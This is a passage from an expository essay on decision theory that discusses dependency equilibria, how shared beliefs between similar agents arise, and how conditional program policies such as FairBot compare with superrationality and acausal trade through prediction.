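The combination gives a definite answer there, but that answer doesn't always agree with the symmetry argument. In the mismatching game, a bargaining solution would give each player 1, but identical players without labels can do no better than randomize and expect 0.5. Bargaining theory assumes the parties can carry out any outcome they agree on, including one that requires them to act differently from each other.

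### Where the beliefs come from

A dependency equilibrium specifies what the players believe about each other, but not why they believe it. Treutlein notes that it also assumes they all share the same beliefs about everyone's actions. He considers this assumption too strong unless something produces the shared beliefs, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation.

For Spohn, players' choices depend on each other because past interaction has given them a common cause. Two business partners, for example, might have learned to cooperate or defect together over years of dealing with each other. Agents in distant parts of the universe have no such history. Treutlein thinks their choices depend on each other because their decision procedures and situations are similar. He suggests that this dependence might be logical, which would require no common cause, or that the similarity itself might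 count as an abstract common cause.

The concept of dependency equilibrium also covers dependence that has nothing to do with reasoning. Suppose a gene makes people likely to cooperate, and two sisters know that either both have it or neither does. One sister's cooperation may then be evidence of the other's, and mutual cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium. A functional decision theorist would defect, just as she would smoke in the smoking lesion case. Evidential decision theorists can say that agents have the same reason to cooperate in every dependency equilibrium, because cooperating is evidence that the others cooperate too. Functional decision theorists have to distinguish cases where the agents' choices are linked through their reasoning from cases where the links have another source.

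Conditional policies, like similarity, can produce the beliefs that make a deal worthwhile. If Alice's program pays only when it can prove that Bob's will send at least $3, Bob is right to expect nothing from her when his sends less. Similarity and conditional policies can therefore support the same equilibrium, so it's impossible to tell from the beliefs alone which of the two produced them.

### Conditional policies under the same tests

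In the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot and the programs that cooperate only with their copies can reproduce the earlier answer, mutual cooperation. But Tennenholtz's folk theorem also allows mutual defection and many unequal outcomes. The theorem about similarity scores rules out unequal outcomes under five conditions, one of which is that the game is symmetric. Alice and Bob's game is not symmetric, so conditional policies still leave 401 deals open to them.

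Players in a program game also have a different reason to cooperate. One player's program causes the other's to cooperate, and even a critic of the symmetry argument can accept that reason.

The difference between trade and the symmetric case is smaller when the agents have no code to read and must rely on prediction. If Alice predicts Bob by accurately working through his reasoning, his decision and her model of it are related in much the same way as the decisions of twins. Lewis treated a prisoner's partner as a replica that happens to be in the next cell. By the same argument, a replica of Bob could be part of Alice's thinking, even if Alice is nothing like him.

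On this account, trade by prediction uses the symmetry argument twice, because Alice and Bob each rely on their similarity to the other's model of them. An imperfect model is comparable to a near-copy, and the agent can estimate the dependence c the same way for both. This fits Oesterheld's suggestion that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, since a twin can use her own reasoning as an excellent model of the other player.

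The idea that a prediction contains a replica of the predicted agent fits some predictions better than others. A program that simulates its opponent contains something like a replica. FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and such a proof isn't a copy of the opponent. The proof resembles a replica only in that FairBot wouldn't have found it if the opponent were a program that defects.

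Unlike the twins, Alice needs a conditional policy to trade, even if she has a perfect replica of Bob. If she would make paperclips whatever the replica did, Bob would have no reason to make any for her.
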